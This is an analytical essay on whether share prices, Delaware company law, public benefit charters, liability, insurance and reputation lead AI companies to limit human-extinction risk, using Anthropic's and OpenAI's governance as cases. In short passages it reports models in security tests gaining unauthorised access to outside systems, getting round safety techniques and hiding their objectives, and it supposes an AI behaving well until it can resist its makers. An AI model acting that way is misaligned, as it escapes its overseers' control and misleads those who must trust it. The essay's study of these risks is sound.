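In 1918 Russia's new Bolshevik government repudiated the country's bonds, as Barro notes. Small savers in France, who had bought many of them, lost their money, but Russia still had its railways, mines and factories, which other people now controlled. The bonds did not become completely worthless, because investors in Paris went on trading them in the hope that some later government would pay. In 1996 Russia agreed to pay France $400 million to settle the old claims.

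Governments more often escape their debts through inflation. In the countries for which Barro has data from the Second World War, government bills lost an average of 18% of their real value a year, compared with 13.5% for shares. Shares also carry political risk. During the German hyperinflation of the early 1920s, the carmaker Daimler's entire stock market value equalled the price of 327 of its cars. One explanation is that investors feared a Communist government would seize the company. Barro suggests that gold, diamonds, and perhaps Swiss bank accounts and people's own skills would hold their value better in such times.

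In Barro's 2005 model, a general default on all assets has the same effect on prices as the end of the world. The model treats everyone as identical, so whatever people lose as investors they get back in some other way. They consume as much as before and have no special need for money after the default. By contrast, real revolutions transfer wealth from some people to others, and those who expect to lose will pay for protection.

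Suppose an investor sees a 5% chance that a new government will seize his shares and halve his consumption. His risk aversion is 4, and for simplicity he is not impatient. A share that pays $1 unless the government seizes it is worth 95 cents to him. A small amount of gold that will be worth $1 in either case is worth $1.75 to him, because a dollar is worth 16 times as much to him after a seizure as it is without one. If the 5% risk is of extinction instead, the share and the gold are both worth 95 cents to him.

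For a company with a survival value of $1 trillion, a 5% chance of seizure and a 5% chance of extinction each lower its market value by $50 billion. If the government seizes the company, somebody else owns it, so the shareholders' loss overstates the loss to the world, apart from any violence and disruption the seizure may bring. But if humanity goes extinct, the $50 billion leaves out nearly everything that people would lose.

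### The end-of-the-world trade

Just before the 2008 financial crisis, banks and hedge funds paid for insurance that they did not expect anyone to honour. *End of the world trade*, by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie in the London Review of Books, describes how traders could insure the safest slice of the debts of 125 large companies. The insurance would pay out only if about a third of the leading companies in Europe, or half of those in North America, went bankrupt. When MacKenzie asked a banker what could cause that in America, the banker could think of only "a revolutionary Marxist government in Washington", apart from an asteroid strike.

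Insuring $10 million of this debt normally cost $2,000 to $3,000 a year. By early November 2007 it cost $20,000 to $30,000. If the price equalled the chance of a full payout multiplied by the amount insured, that chance would have risen from about 1 in 4,000 a year to about 1 in 400.

MacKenzie gives other reasons for the rise. The buyers had no reason to think the sellers would survive such a collapse, and some sellers were specialist bond insurers that would almost certainly have failed long before any payment was due. Buyers wanted the insurance because its price rose when credit markets worsened, which offset losses on their other investments. They also had to show that they had reduced their risks before they could record the profits on their deals, and their bonuses depended on those profits. As the crisis grew, investors who had sold insurance with borrowed money feared they would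 have to buy it back, and few people were willing to sell more.

MacKenzie thinks selling the insurance at these prices was almost certainly a good long-term bet. But if the price rose further first, the seller would have to record a loss and would usually have to hand collateral to the buyer. The buyer could therefore gain from the trade without any company going bankrupt.

*Bets on an Extreme Future* similarly proposes betting on how people will bet on extreme events when those events are closer. Winners can collect because the payment comes before the disaster. This works only if people's views change while there is still time to pay, and the end-of-the-world trade shows that prices can move for reasons that have little to do with the disaster. At times in the crisis, the price made sense only if the bankruptcy of one leading company would bring down almost all the others.

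### OpenAI's warning about money

OpenAI used to warn investors that their claims might lose their meaning. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, the company advised them in the operating agreement of its for-profit arm to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to tell what role money would have in a "post-AGI world". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. heise online's *Investments are donations* reports a similar warning on OpenAI's website.

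The warning does not specify what would happen to money. AI might make everyone so rich that nobody needs money. The columnist Matt Levine, whom the programmer Simon Willison quotes, imagined that OpenAI would pay its investors what it owes them and then solve all of humanity's problems, and that capitalism would end. The investors' remaining wealth would be worthless, but they would not need it. Alternatively, a government or a small group that controls the AI might refuse to honour other people's shares. Investors would then be in the position of the French savers, and land or other property outside the group's control might keep its value. People who had bought AI shares in case AI took their wages would lose that protection when they needed it.

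OpenAI changed its structure in October 2025. All its investors now own the same ordinary kind of stock, and the warning no longer appears on the company's page *Our structure*. In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidential papers that would allow it to sell shares to the public. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that investors valued the company at $852 billion at the time.

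That valuation does not show that investors thought the warning was wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, quotes a calculation based on the work of the economist Anton Korinek that would value OpenAI at $30.9 trillion if it developed AGI. Ignoring interest and any extra return for risk, a buyer who expected the shares to be worth either that much or nothing would pay $852 billion if the chance of the higher value were just under 3%. The price would be the same whether the shares became worthless through bankruptcy, seizure, universal plenty or extinction.

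## What a board that maximizes market value would risk

A 10% chance of bankruptcy and a 10% chance of human extinction take the same amount off a share price. A board that tries to maximize that price will therefore accept either risk for the same potential gain.

Suppose a board is deciding whether to release a powerful AI system without further testing. If it waits, extinction risk is δ₀ and the company's survival value is V₀. If it goes ahead, they are δ₁ and V₁. Market value is (1 − δ)V, so the board goes ahead if:

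(1 − δ₁)V₁ > (1 − δ₀)V₀

Rearranging gives the limit on the risk it will accept:

δ₁ < 1 − (1 − δ₀) × (V₀ ÷ V₁)

| Effect of the plan on survival value | Limit if there was no risk before | Limit if the risk was already 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by 1% | 1.0% | 10.9% |
| Rises by 10% | 9.1% | 18.2% |
| Doubles | 50% | 55% |
| Rises tenfold | 90% | 91% |

A company worth $1 trillion could add $20 billion to its market value with a plan that doubles its value if humanity survives but has a 49% chance of causing extinction, because 51% of $2 trillion is $1.02 trillion. The plan's expected death toll would be 3.9 billion people.

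AI companies may well face choices that could bring very large gains. The calculation that put OpenAI at $30.9 trillion if it developed AGI implies a 36-fold rise from the $852 billion at which investors valued it. If a plan were sure to bring that rise as long as humanity survived, a board that maximizes market value would accept up to a 97% risk of human extinction.

Smaller gambles can also add up to a large risk of extinction. Suppose that each of a series of plans raises survival value by 10% and carries a 5% chance of extinction. Each adds 4.5% to market value, so the board accepts them all. Once it has approved 14, humanity's chance of surviving them all is 49%. If people survive, they will see a company worth 3.8 times as much as before and no sign of the danger.

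### Why investors' caution does not tighten the limit

Most people would demand far more to accept a second 10% chance of death than to accept the first. But under the board's rule, each percentage point of extinction risk removes 1% of survival value, whether it is the first point or the fiftieth. Investors' dislike of risk affects only V, through the weights on the states in which people are alive.

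Even a company's bankruptcy worries a diversified investor very little. Take an owner who has $10 million in one company and $1 million elsewhere, with marginal utility equal to one divided by wealth. If a plan will either double the company's value or bankrupt it, this owner will accept a chance of bankruptcy of up to 21%. An investor with the same $11 million but only $10,000 in the company will accept almost 50%. In *Joy v. North*, a 1982 American case, Judge Ralph Winter gave this as a reason for courts to tolerate risky business decisions. He wrote that investors who hold many shares will find large losses on some offset by larger gains on others. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) adds that such investors push companies to maximize expected returns, even when this makes individual companies more likely to fail.

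Extinction would destroy all of a diversified investor's shares at once, so gains on some could not make up for losses on others. Such an investor might therefore want the board to be more careful. If all the world's companies are worth $200 trillion, and the plan adds $1 trillion to one of them at no cost to the rest, an investor who owns a slice of every company gains only if the added extinction risk is below 0.5%, a hundredth of the company's own 50% limit. But the investor's other holdings don't affect what this company's shares will pay, and so don't affect their price. A board that maximizes market value will still accept a risk of almost 50%.

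James McRitchie, a shareholder in Meta, went to court to make its board adopt the stricter view. He argued that Meta's directors owed their duties to its shareholders as diversified investors, and so had to consider the damage that Meta did to the wider economy. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Laster (2024), a judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery, which specialises in company law, dismissed the claim and described McRitchie as having "rediscovered the concept of externalities". He held that directors serve shareholders as investors in that one company.

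### Pay that depends on beating rivals

Many large companies award shares to their executives based on how the company's shares perform against those of rivals or an index. This avoids rewarding or punishing executives for market-wide rises and falls. It also removes the small penalty that market value places on extinction risk, because extinction would wipe out every company alike.

Suppose a plan raises a company's survival value by 10%, leaves other companies' survival values unchanged, and increases the chance of extinction from zero to 20%.

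| | Before the plan | After the plan | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market value of the company | $1 trillion | $880 billion | −12% |
| Market value of the other companies in the index | $50 trillion | $40 trillion | −20% |
| The company as a share of the others' value | 2.0% | 2.2% | +10% |

A board that maximizes market value will reject this plan, but an executive whose award depends on beating the index will favour it. The factor (1 − δ) cancels when the company is compared with the index, as it does when an investor chooses between two companies, so any increase in survival value is worth having on this measure, whatever the extinction risk.

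The cancellation is not always complete. In Chen's model, the risk of extinction lowered the price of AI shares by 23% and other shares by 10%, so an AI executive measured against a broad index would still fall behind. One measured only against other AI companies would fall behind much less. The risk also reduces the expected award if the danger comes before the payment date, because the executive might not live to collect it. But awards of this kind often pay out after about three years, and the danger may come later.

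Executives paid in ordinary shares, with no comparison to other companies, would at least be slightly worse off as the risk of extinction rose. According to McRitchie's complaint, Meta paid its executives largely in equity and judged them only on Meta's own results. He objected that this gave them no reason to care about damage to the rest of the economy.

### Directors who would die too

No sane director would vote for a coin toss between doubling the share price and killing everybody, including their own children. This is the natural objection to the calculation, and it is correct for large gambles.

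According to Laster's opinion, Meta requires directors who are not employees to own at least $750,000 of its shares, so a director with the minimum holding would gain $750,000 if the shares doubled. At the American value of a statistical life, $10 million, that gain would offset at most a 7.5% chance of death, and less in practice because the rate holds only for small risks. A selfish director would therefore accept only a chance of death far below 50%.

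Self-preservation is a weaker protection when the risk is small. The same director would value avoiding a 0.1% chance of death at about $10,000, which a 1.4% rise in the share price would cover, even though the expected number of deaths at that risk is 8 million. Directors may also underestimate the risk or think a rival will take it anyway.

They may even think the risk is high and carry on. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. He would not necessarily accept such a risk for a higher share price, since he and his co-founders told investors that they had started the company largely to help the world avoid AI's dangers. But fear for their own lives has evidently not kept them out of the industry.

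The reply also undermines the rule as a standard of conduct, the lawyers' term for what directors ought to do, because it relies on directors abandoning market value as a goal when it matters most. Under the rule, a director who rejects a profitable plan because it would kill him is putting a private interest ahead of the shareholders' money, much like one who fights off a generous takeover to keep his job. Nobody would condemn the first director, which suggests that the rule is at fault.

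### What Delaware law allows

Many of America's largest companies, including Meta and Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, whose law gives directors a great deal of freedom. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess decisions directors make in good faith, with adequate information and without a conflict of interest. The CLS Blue Sky post concludes from *McRitchie* that a board may choose to avoid harming outsiders, but shareholders cannot use the courts to make it do so.

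Directors of an ordinary company can usually defend caution as good for shareholders in the long run. In 1969 the Court of Chancery upheld a company's gift to charity because its directors rationally believed the gift would help the company. In *Unocal*, in the 1980s, the Delaware Supreme Court let directors facing a hostile takeover consider its effects on employees, customers and perhaps the wider community. Laster reads both cases as letting directors help others in order to benefit the company and its shareholders.

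This argument justifies only limited spending on reducing extinction risk. In the earlier example, a one-point cut in the risk added $10 billion to the company's market value. If that cut cost $11 billion, directors could cite uncertainty about the risk, or the lawsuits and lost customers that could follow a smaller accident, and a court would be unlikely to check their calculations. They would find it much harder to show that a cut costing $200 billion was good for shareholders' investment. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, directors have more discretion than this, because Delaware law does not require a board to pursue profits at the cost of harms it wants to avoid.

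The same freedom protects a reckless board. If no statute forbids a dangerous release, a shareholder who objects to the risk to humanity would have little chance of persuading a Delaware court to stop it. But directors may not knowingly break the law for profit, so a safety statute would bind them even if compliance lowered the share price. Laster therefore considers state company law the wrong tool for addressing harm to outsiders. Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, likewise argues that external regulation should keep the benefits of AI well above its harms.

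Directors' freedom also narrows when a company is up for sale. After deciding to sell the cosmetics maker Revlon, its directors favoured one bidder partly because the bidder promised to support the value of notes the company had issued. The Delaware Supreme Court held that they should have sought the best price for shareholders. Under that rule, the board of an ordinary AI company that had decided to sell could not accept a lower bid simply because the buyer would be more careful.

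Founders who dislike these rules can change them in the company's charter before selling any shares. Laster points out that a charter can limit a company's purpose or tailor its directors' duties, so it could include a limit on catastrophic risk.

### The duty to balance

Since 2013 Delaware has also offered a ready-made alternative, the public benefit corporation. The Delaware Code's *§ 365. Duties of directors* (2024) requires directors of these corporations to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Nearly two dozen such companies have listed their shares or plan to, according to *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, an article by the law firm Weil.

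In July 2026 the Court of Chancery decided for the first time whether the *Revlon* rule applies to public benefit corporations. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) reports that it does not, because a duty to get the highest price conflicts with the board's duty to balance stockholders' financial interests with other interests. The board may therefore accept a lower bid from a safer buyer.

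The statute does not fix how much each interest should count. The effect is easiest to see if the board values the world's eight billion lives at $1 million each, or $8,000 trillion in total, and gives this sum a weight between zero and one. The board then maximizes (1 − δ) × (V + weight × $8,000 trillion). The table shows the highest extinction risk it would accept, starting from none, to double the survival value of a $1 trillion company.

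| Weight on lives | Highest extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 10 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 82 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 802 |
| 1 | 1 in 8,002 |

These figures leave out the product's value to people other than shareholders, which could be large if AI cures diseases. If the product brought every living person a benefit worth $10,000, a board that gave lives their full weight would accept a risk of about 1%.

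One board could thus accept four thousand times as much danger as another, and both could say they had balanced the three interests. The people in danger could not sue over the choice, because the statute gives directors no duty to them individually. Shareholders could try, but they would face obstacles, according to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), a study of OpenAI and Anthropic by two Harvard legal scholars.

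OpenAI's for-profit arm is also a public benefit corporation, and its charter requires directors to consider only the mission of making AI benefit humanity when they decide matters of safety and security. Anthropic's charter has no such requirement.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic, which is much larger than any public benefit corporation that listed before it, spent more than 90 pages of its October 2026 prospectus on risks to investors. *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts that section at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta. Besides warning generally about existential risk, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. It said that models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, which might make it less able to measure whether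 they behave as intended. It also doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophe.

Anthropic described most of these dangers as things that "could adversely affect our business". Lists of risk factors are normally meant to tell investors how they might lose money, so a reader learns what an accident might do to Anthropic's sales and reputation but much less about what it might do to everybody else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

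The document still shows a conflict between profit and safety. Anthropic told investors that its success depends largely on building the most capable models, and that capabilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Building more capable models may therefore raise both V and δ in the board's rule.

The people who decide how much δ to accept are, for the most part, not the people who bought shares in the offering. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock:

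| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | Almost none | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |

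The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, is meant to help keep the company to its balancing duty. According to the prospectus, the directors it elects will make up a majority of the board, but Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the trust chooses only three of the seven directors by itself. The other shareholders choose three more, and the founders have most of those votes. The trust nominates the seventh, who may have the deciding vote, but a committee that the founders are likely to control must approve that director's appointment or removal.

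Buyers of Class A shares therefore cannot make Anthropic maximize market value, even if they all act together. How much the company values human lives depends mostly on its founders, with the trust as a partial check. The founders also own ordinary shares, so they gain when the price rises. They have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens their personal motive to raise it, but a founder with ambitious charitable plans may still want as much money as possible.

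### Critics who expect too little restraint

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly. Public benefit is harder to measure than profit, so a company can usually describe what it wants to do as good for humanity. Kreps suspects that people in Silicon Valley sincerely believe their own work is good for humanity, and may not ask the right questions about it. She also expects competition, including from Chinese companies, to tempt Anthropic and OpenAI to loosen their safeguards.

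There is already some evidence for the last point. Fried and Reiter cite a Wall Street Journal report from February 2026 that Anthropic had weakened a commitment to pause work on dangerous models, so that it would no longer pause if a competitor had released a model that was as good or better. This may be reasonable, since a pause does little for humanity if somebody else releases the same thing, but it lets the least careful competitor set the level of danger.

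Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, sees value in the structure. He thinks Twitter's directors had to sell to Elon Musk in 2022 because his offer was so high, even if they thought him the wrong owner, and a public benefit charter is meant to prevent that. But he doubts the trust can do much to hold Anthropic to its mission. Trustees cannot make everyday decisions. If they disagree with the board, they must remove directors, and they may not be able to remove a majority. Mowshowitz goes further, arguing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

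### Guardians who can override investors

Fried and Reiter use "guardians" to mean people who can put a mission ahead of investors' wishes and whom investors did not choose. They agree that such guardians may do too little, but argue that they may also do too much. They found only three companies whose guardians had a mission sharply at odds with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They think the guardians at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI hurt or endangered investors and also set back their own cause.

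When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave the brand's social mission to an independent board that chose its own successors. In 2021 that board announced that Ben & Jerry's Israeli licensee would lose its licence, because it considered sales in Israel contrary to the mission. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold their Unilever investments. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, estimates that Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel, against the board's wishes.

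OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, apparently in part over safety concerns. About 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within days, most of the directors who had dismissed him left, and several safety-minded researchers later founded competing companies. Fried and Reiter conclude that OpenAI may well have become less safe as a result.

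These cases support a narrower conclusion than the one Fried and Reiter draw. In both, the guardians failed because others could bypass them. Unilever could deal directly with the licensee, and OpenAI's staff could take their skills elsewhere. This is evidence against guardians whose authority exists mainly on paper, but it is less clear that stronger guardians would have done worse. Two failures are also a small sample. Losses to investors prove little on their own, as Fried and Reiter accept, because a guardian who prevents a disaster may have to give up much profit.

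Fried and Reiter prefer a safeguard they call a kill switch. A large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can change the terms of the trust without the trustees' consent, and so presumably dismiss the guardians. Anthropic had not disclosed how large the majority must be. Fried and Reiter expect the threat to keep trustees from acting unreasonably. They doubt that shareholders would carry it out when humanity was really in danger, partly because of public criticism and possible government action.

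That depends on what shareholders care about when they vote. Suppose the trust's directors block a plan that would double a $1 trillion company's survival value but carry a 5% chance of extinction. Blocking it costs shareholders $900 billion of market value. Shareholders who cared only about the price would have a strong reason to use the switch, and using it would remove the guardians in the kind of case the company appointed them for.

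The listing changed who could remove the trust. The Class F share fixed the founders' votes at 50.1% on general matters, whereas Fried and Reiter, writing in May 2026, had expected new share sales to dilute the founders' holdings and so make removal easier for other investors. If Mowshowitz has read the filing correctly, the trustees now have more to fear from the founders and employees than from outside investors.

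Even effective guardians would control only their own company. Fried and Reiter warn that if one company gives up a profitable project for its mission, companies without guardians will rush to take it up. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic as accepting a similar limit in its filing, since the company does not intend to slow development of the most advanced AI unless the rest of the industry slows down too.

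## How far liability, insurance and reputation fill the gap

A board that cares only about the share price still has reasons to prevent accidents. Survivors can sue the company, regulators can fine it and customers can leave. If the same precautions also make extinction less likely, they give humanity some protection, even though the board never considered the lives at stake. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) accepts that nobody can insure against extinction, but expects preventing lesser catastrophes to help prevent it, to the extent that the two risks are correlated.

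### One precaution against two dangers

Suppose an AI company would be worth $1 trillion if nothing went wrong. Its new system has a 20% chance of causing an accident that humanity survives, which would cost the company $350 billion in damages, fines and lost business. It also has a 1% chance of causing extinction. Each round of safety testing costs $2 billion and halves both risks.

Before any testing, the accident costs the company $70 billion on average and extinction costs it $10 billion. A board that maximizes market value pays for another round as long as:

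½ × (accident risk × $350 billion + extinction risk × $1 trillion) > $2 billion

The first round saves $40 billion and the fifth saves $2.5 billion. A sixth would save only $1.25 billion, so the board stops at five. The table compares this with a board that faces no accident risk, and with a decision that also values each of the world's eight billion lives at $1 million.

| What the decision takes into account | Rounds of testing | Cost | Remaining extinction risk | Expected deaths from extinction |
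|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's loss from extinction only | 2 | $4 billion | 1 in 400 | 20 million |
| Company's losses from extinction and the accident | 5 | $10 billion | 1 in 3,200 | 2.5 million |
| Those losses and the value of lives | 15 | $30 billion | 1 in 3.3 million | 2,400 |

Fear of the accident makes extinction one-eighth as likely, so the objection matters. But the remaining risk is about a thousand times higher than it would be if the people making the decision took lives into account.

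Making accidents more expensive for the company would not close that gap, because shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth. Even if the accident wiped out the company's entire $1 trillion market value, the board would pay for only one more round.

### When preventing accidents does not prevent extinction

These results assume that testing reduces both risks equally. Trout argues that competition pushes AI companies to fix the failures that customers notice. A chatbot that invents facts is less useful, and the first company to fix this would gain a large advantage. Work on rare catastrophes brings no such reward, and a start-up losing money may not be able to wait for one. If testing prevents only ordinary accidents, and preventing extinction takes separate research that costs the same per round, the board will buy five rounds of testing but only two of research, leaving extinction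 risk at 1 in 400.

Trout argues that companies neglect catastrophic risks, citing reports of rushed safety evaluations and OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on the control of superhuman AI. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Fewer respondents chose "much more" when the examples of safety research included unfair or biased decisions. The survey is weak evidence of neglect because it measures what researchers want rather than what companies spend.

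Fixing ordinary failures could increase the danger. Trout suggests that AI mistakes have stayed small partly because people are slow to use unreliable systems for important work, such as the core business of banks. Once a company makes its system reliable, that obstacle is gone, and the system may control much more by the time a rarer fault appears.

A company may also find it cheaper to prevent familiar kinds of accident than to fix their underlying cause. For example, a filter could block the kinds of request that led to past accidents without changing how the model behaves in unfamiliar situations. Suppose each such patch costs $500 million and halves the accident risk, but doesn't reduce the risk of extinction. The cheapest combination for the company is then five patches and two rounds of testing. Compared with five rounds of testing and no patches, this makes accidents four times rarer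 and extinction eight times more likely, so anyone who judged the company by its accident record would wrongly think it had become safer.

Some companies may hide failures. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and the case began to expose failings on both sides. According to Trout, the companies suddenly settled after pressure from other plant owners. AI models might also hide failures from the company that made them. Nolan reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes ways round safety techniques, including models concealing their objectives or behaviour.

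The worst failure may give no warning. An AI system whose goals conflict with its makers' could behave well until it was able to resist them. Customers, courts and insurers would then have no earlier accident to react to, and the board would have no more reason to test than in the first row of the table.

### Reputation

One company's accident can damage all of its rivals. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years, including those of companies that had done nothing wrong. Trout expects that a serious AI accident could do similar harm to the whole AI industry. Each company therefore has reason to want its rivals to be careful, but it bears only part of the cost of its own carelessness.

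Suppose the company in the example has four rivals of the same size, and the accident would also cost each of them $350 billion. A body acting for all five companies would want seven rounds of testing, instead of the five that the company pays for on its own. Seven rounds would reduce extinction risk to 1 in 12,800.

After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and sends operators report cards. Operators must belong to it to get cover from the industry's own insurer, which uses the inspections to set premiums. Trout considers this an unusually successful case of self-regulation, but says it works partly because federal regulators can revoke a plant's licence.

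Nuclear operators formed their own industry body only after an accident that everyone survived, and AI companies might not get such a warning. The AI industry's closest equivalent to that body, the Frontier Model Forum, has a very long way to go, according to one commentator.

### Why lawsuits stop short of extinction

Damages compensate people for harm that has already happened. After extinction, nobody would be left to sue, hear the case or pay.

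Lawsuits stop deterring companies at death tolls far below one that leaves no survivors. At $10 million per death, damages for 100,000 deaths would equal the entire value of a $1 trillion company. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, writes in Noema that a company whose AI killed a million people would go bankrupt and exhaust any plausible insurance. Beyond that point, he argues, the company has no financial reason to care how much more harm it might do.

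Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay what it owes its victims. In 2025, Trout thought that giants such as Microsoft could survive a $20 billion bill but many AI start-ups could not. He saw Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, as a possible exception because investors might give it more money. Its value has since risen almost thirtyfold, so $20 billion is a much smaller threat to it, but a catastrophe could cost far more than that. A government might also rescue a company it considered vital to the economy or national security, which would further weaken the company's incentive to avoid harm.

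### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He calls these risks uninsurable, and wants courts to charge companies for them when a smaller accident comes to light. His proposal has several steps:

1. Courts hold AI developers liable for the harm they cause even if nobody can prove negligence. They already treat people who blast with dynamite or keep wild animals in this way.
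2. When an accident happens that the company can afford to pay for, the court asks whether it was a near miss, meaning that the same conduct also risked an uninsurable catastrophe.
3. If it was, the court estimates how likely that catastrophe was and how much harm it would have done.
4. The court adds punitive damages, which are payments on top of compensation, to make the company pay for that risk.

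More recently, Weil has also proposed a liability insurance requirement that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to a Harvard College (2026) advertisement for one of his talks.

In simplified form, the calculation in the last step is:

punitive damages = expected harm from the catastrophe ÷ chance of the near miss

If a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction, the expected harm is $8 billion, at $1 million for each of 8 billion lives. The same fault has a 10% chance of causing a small accident that does $50 million of damage. If the small accident happens, the company pays $50 million in compensation and $80 billion in punitive damages. Before the release, a 10% chance of paying $80 billion costs the company $8 billion on average, equal to the expected harm from extinction. The company therefore has a reason to reduce the extinction risk before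 anything goes wrong.

Punitive damages still cannot exceed what the company can pay. If it is worth $1 trillion and the chance of the near miss is 10%, it will pay at most $100 billion on average. That equals the expected harm from a 1-in-80,000 chance of extinction, so at any higher risk the company would pay for only part of the expected harm. Anthropic's chief executive has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10–25%, far above that level.

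American law is another obstacle. The US Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. The punitive damages in this example are 1,600 times the compensation. A legislature could authorise larger awards, but courts might still reduce them.

A reader of Weil's post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* warned that if near misses are expensive, companies may prevent them without reducing the catastrophic risk. Weil agrees that this could happen. He proposes making damages depend heavily on how far preventing the small accident would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. If the cheapest way to halve the accident risk would have cut extinction risk by only 5%, a tenth as much, the court might award $8 billion instead of $80 billion.

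This removes the extra reward for patches that do nothing about extinction. But the court would need to estimate the chance of extinction and how much a precaution the company never took would have changed it. Experts disagree widely about the first number, and a jury would probably find the second even harder to estimate.

Weil concedes that liability can deter large disasters only if smaller, more likely ones come with them, so his proposal does not work for dangers without near misses. He doubts that any politically viable policy would do much about those dangers, though he planned to study the question further. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI adds that a company that advances the technology may push its rivals to move faster and take less care. Courts could not reasonably make the first company pay for what its rivals then do.

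Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mostly fill gaps until regulators impose proper rules. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deserves the central role because it deals directly with the main policy problem. His case is reasonable for risks that produce near misses, since a company usually knows more than a regulator about which precautions would work. But the three scholars' position is stronger for sudden extinction, because a regulator can act before any accident.

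### What insurers can cover

Insurance could guarantee that victims receive something when a company goes bankrupt. It can also make accidents more likely, because a company that has passed on the cost of its mistakes has less reason to avoid them. Insurers can reduce this moral hazard by inspecting customers, charging careless ones more or refusing to cover them. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, argues that the benefits of insurance sometimes outweigh the moral hazard.

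Insurers prefer losses that are accidental, can be estimated and have a known maximum. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) includes all three among its criteria for what insurers can cover. Insurers have no record of human extinction from which to estimate the loss, no insurer could bear the cost, and nobody would be left to claim on the policy.

Even a survivable catastrophe can be too large for insurance to cover. Trout estimates that a single company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover by combining several policies. At $10 million per death, that would compensate for 2,000 deaths. All American property and liability insurers have about $1.1 trillion of spare capital, enough for 110,000 deaths, but they also need it for hurricanes, fires and car crashes.

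Anthropic warns in its prospectus that even the whole industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe. This is plausible, since Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that the company's insurance did not fully cover a much smaller bill, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic has also promised to cover some losses for other parties without an upper limit.

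Existing insurance policies leave out many of the worst cases. According to Trout, they almost certainly exclude losses from war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Insurers have also begun to exclude AI risks by name. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, warns about this retreat in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. It notes that insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and that even then insurers mostly priced the risk without building the means to check whether their customers were secure.

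An insurer also has much less money at stake than a large AI company. If an insurer covers the first $20 billion of the accident in the earlier example, it expects to pay $4 billion. One round of testing would save it $2 billion, which is exactly what the round costs, while the company already has a reason to pay for five rounds.

An insurer can add little if managers already weigh the risks properly, but it might help if they are overconfident or too focused on beating their rivals. Trout thinks these are bigger problems than companies being unable to pay. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. An insurer could insist on precautions that managers under pressure would skip.

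### Charging for the risk in advance

Nobody can collect from a company after extinction, but a government can charge it beforehand if it has a price for the risk. Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, reported on an attempt to bring that risk into economics in issue 459 of his AI newsletter, *Import AI*, under the heading "pricing the extinction risk of AI systems". He drew on a lecture by Andrew Leigh, the Australian minister, published by the Australian Treasury.

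Leigh adapts a standard formula for the welfare of society:

welfare = expected value of the sum over time of (discount factor × wellbeing × *S*)

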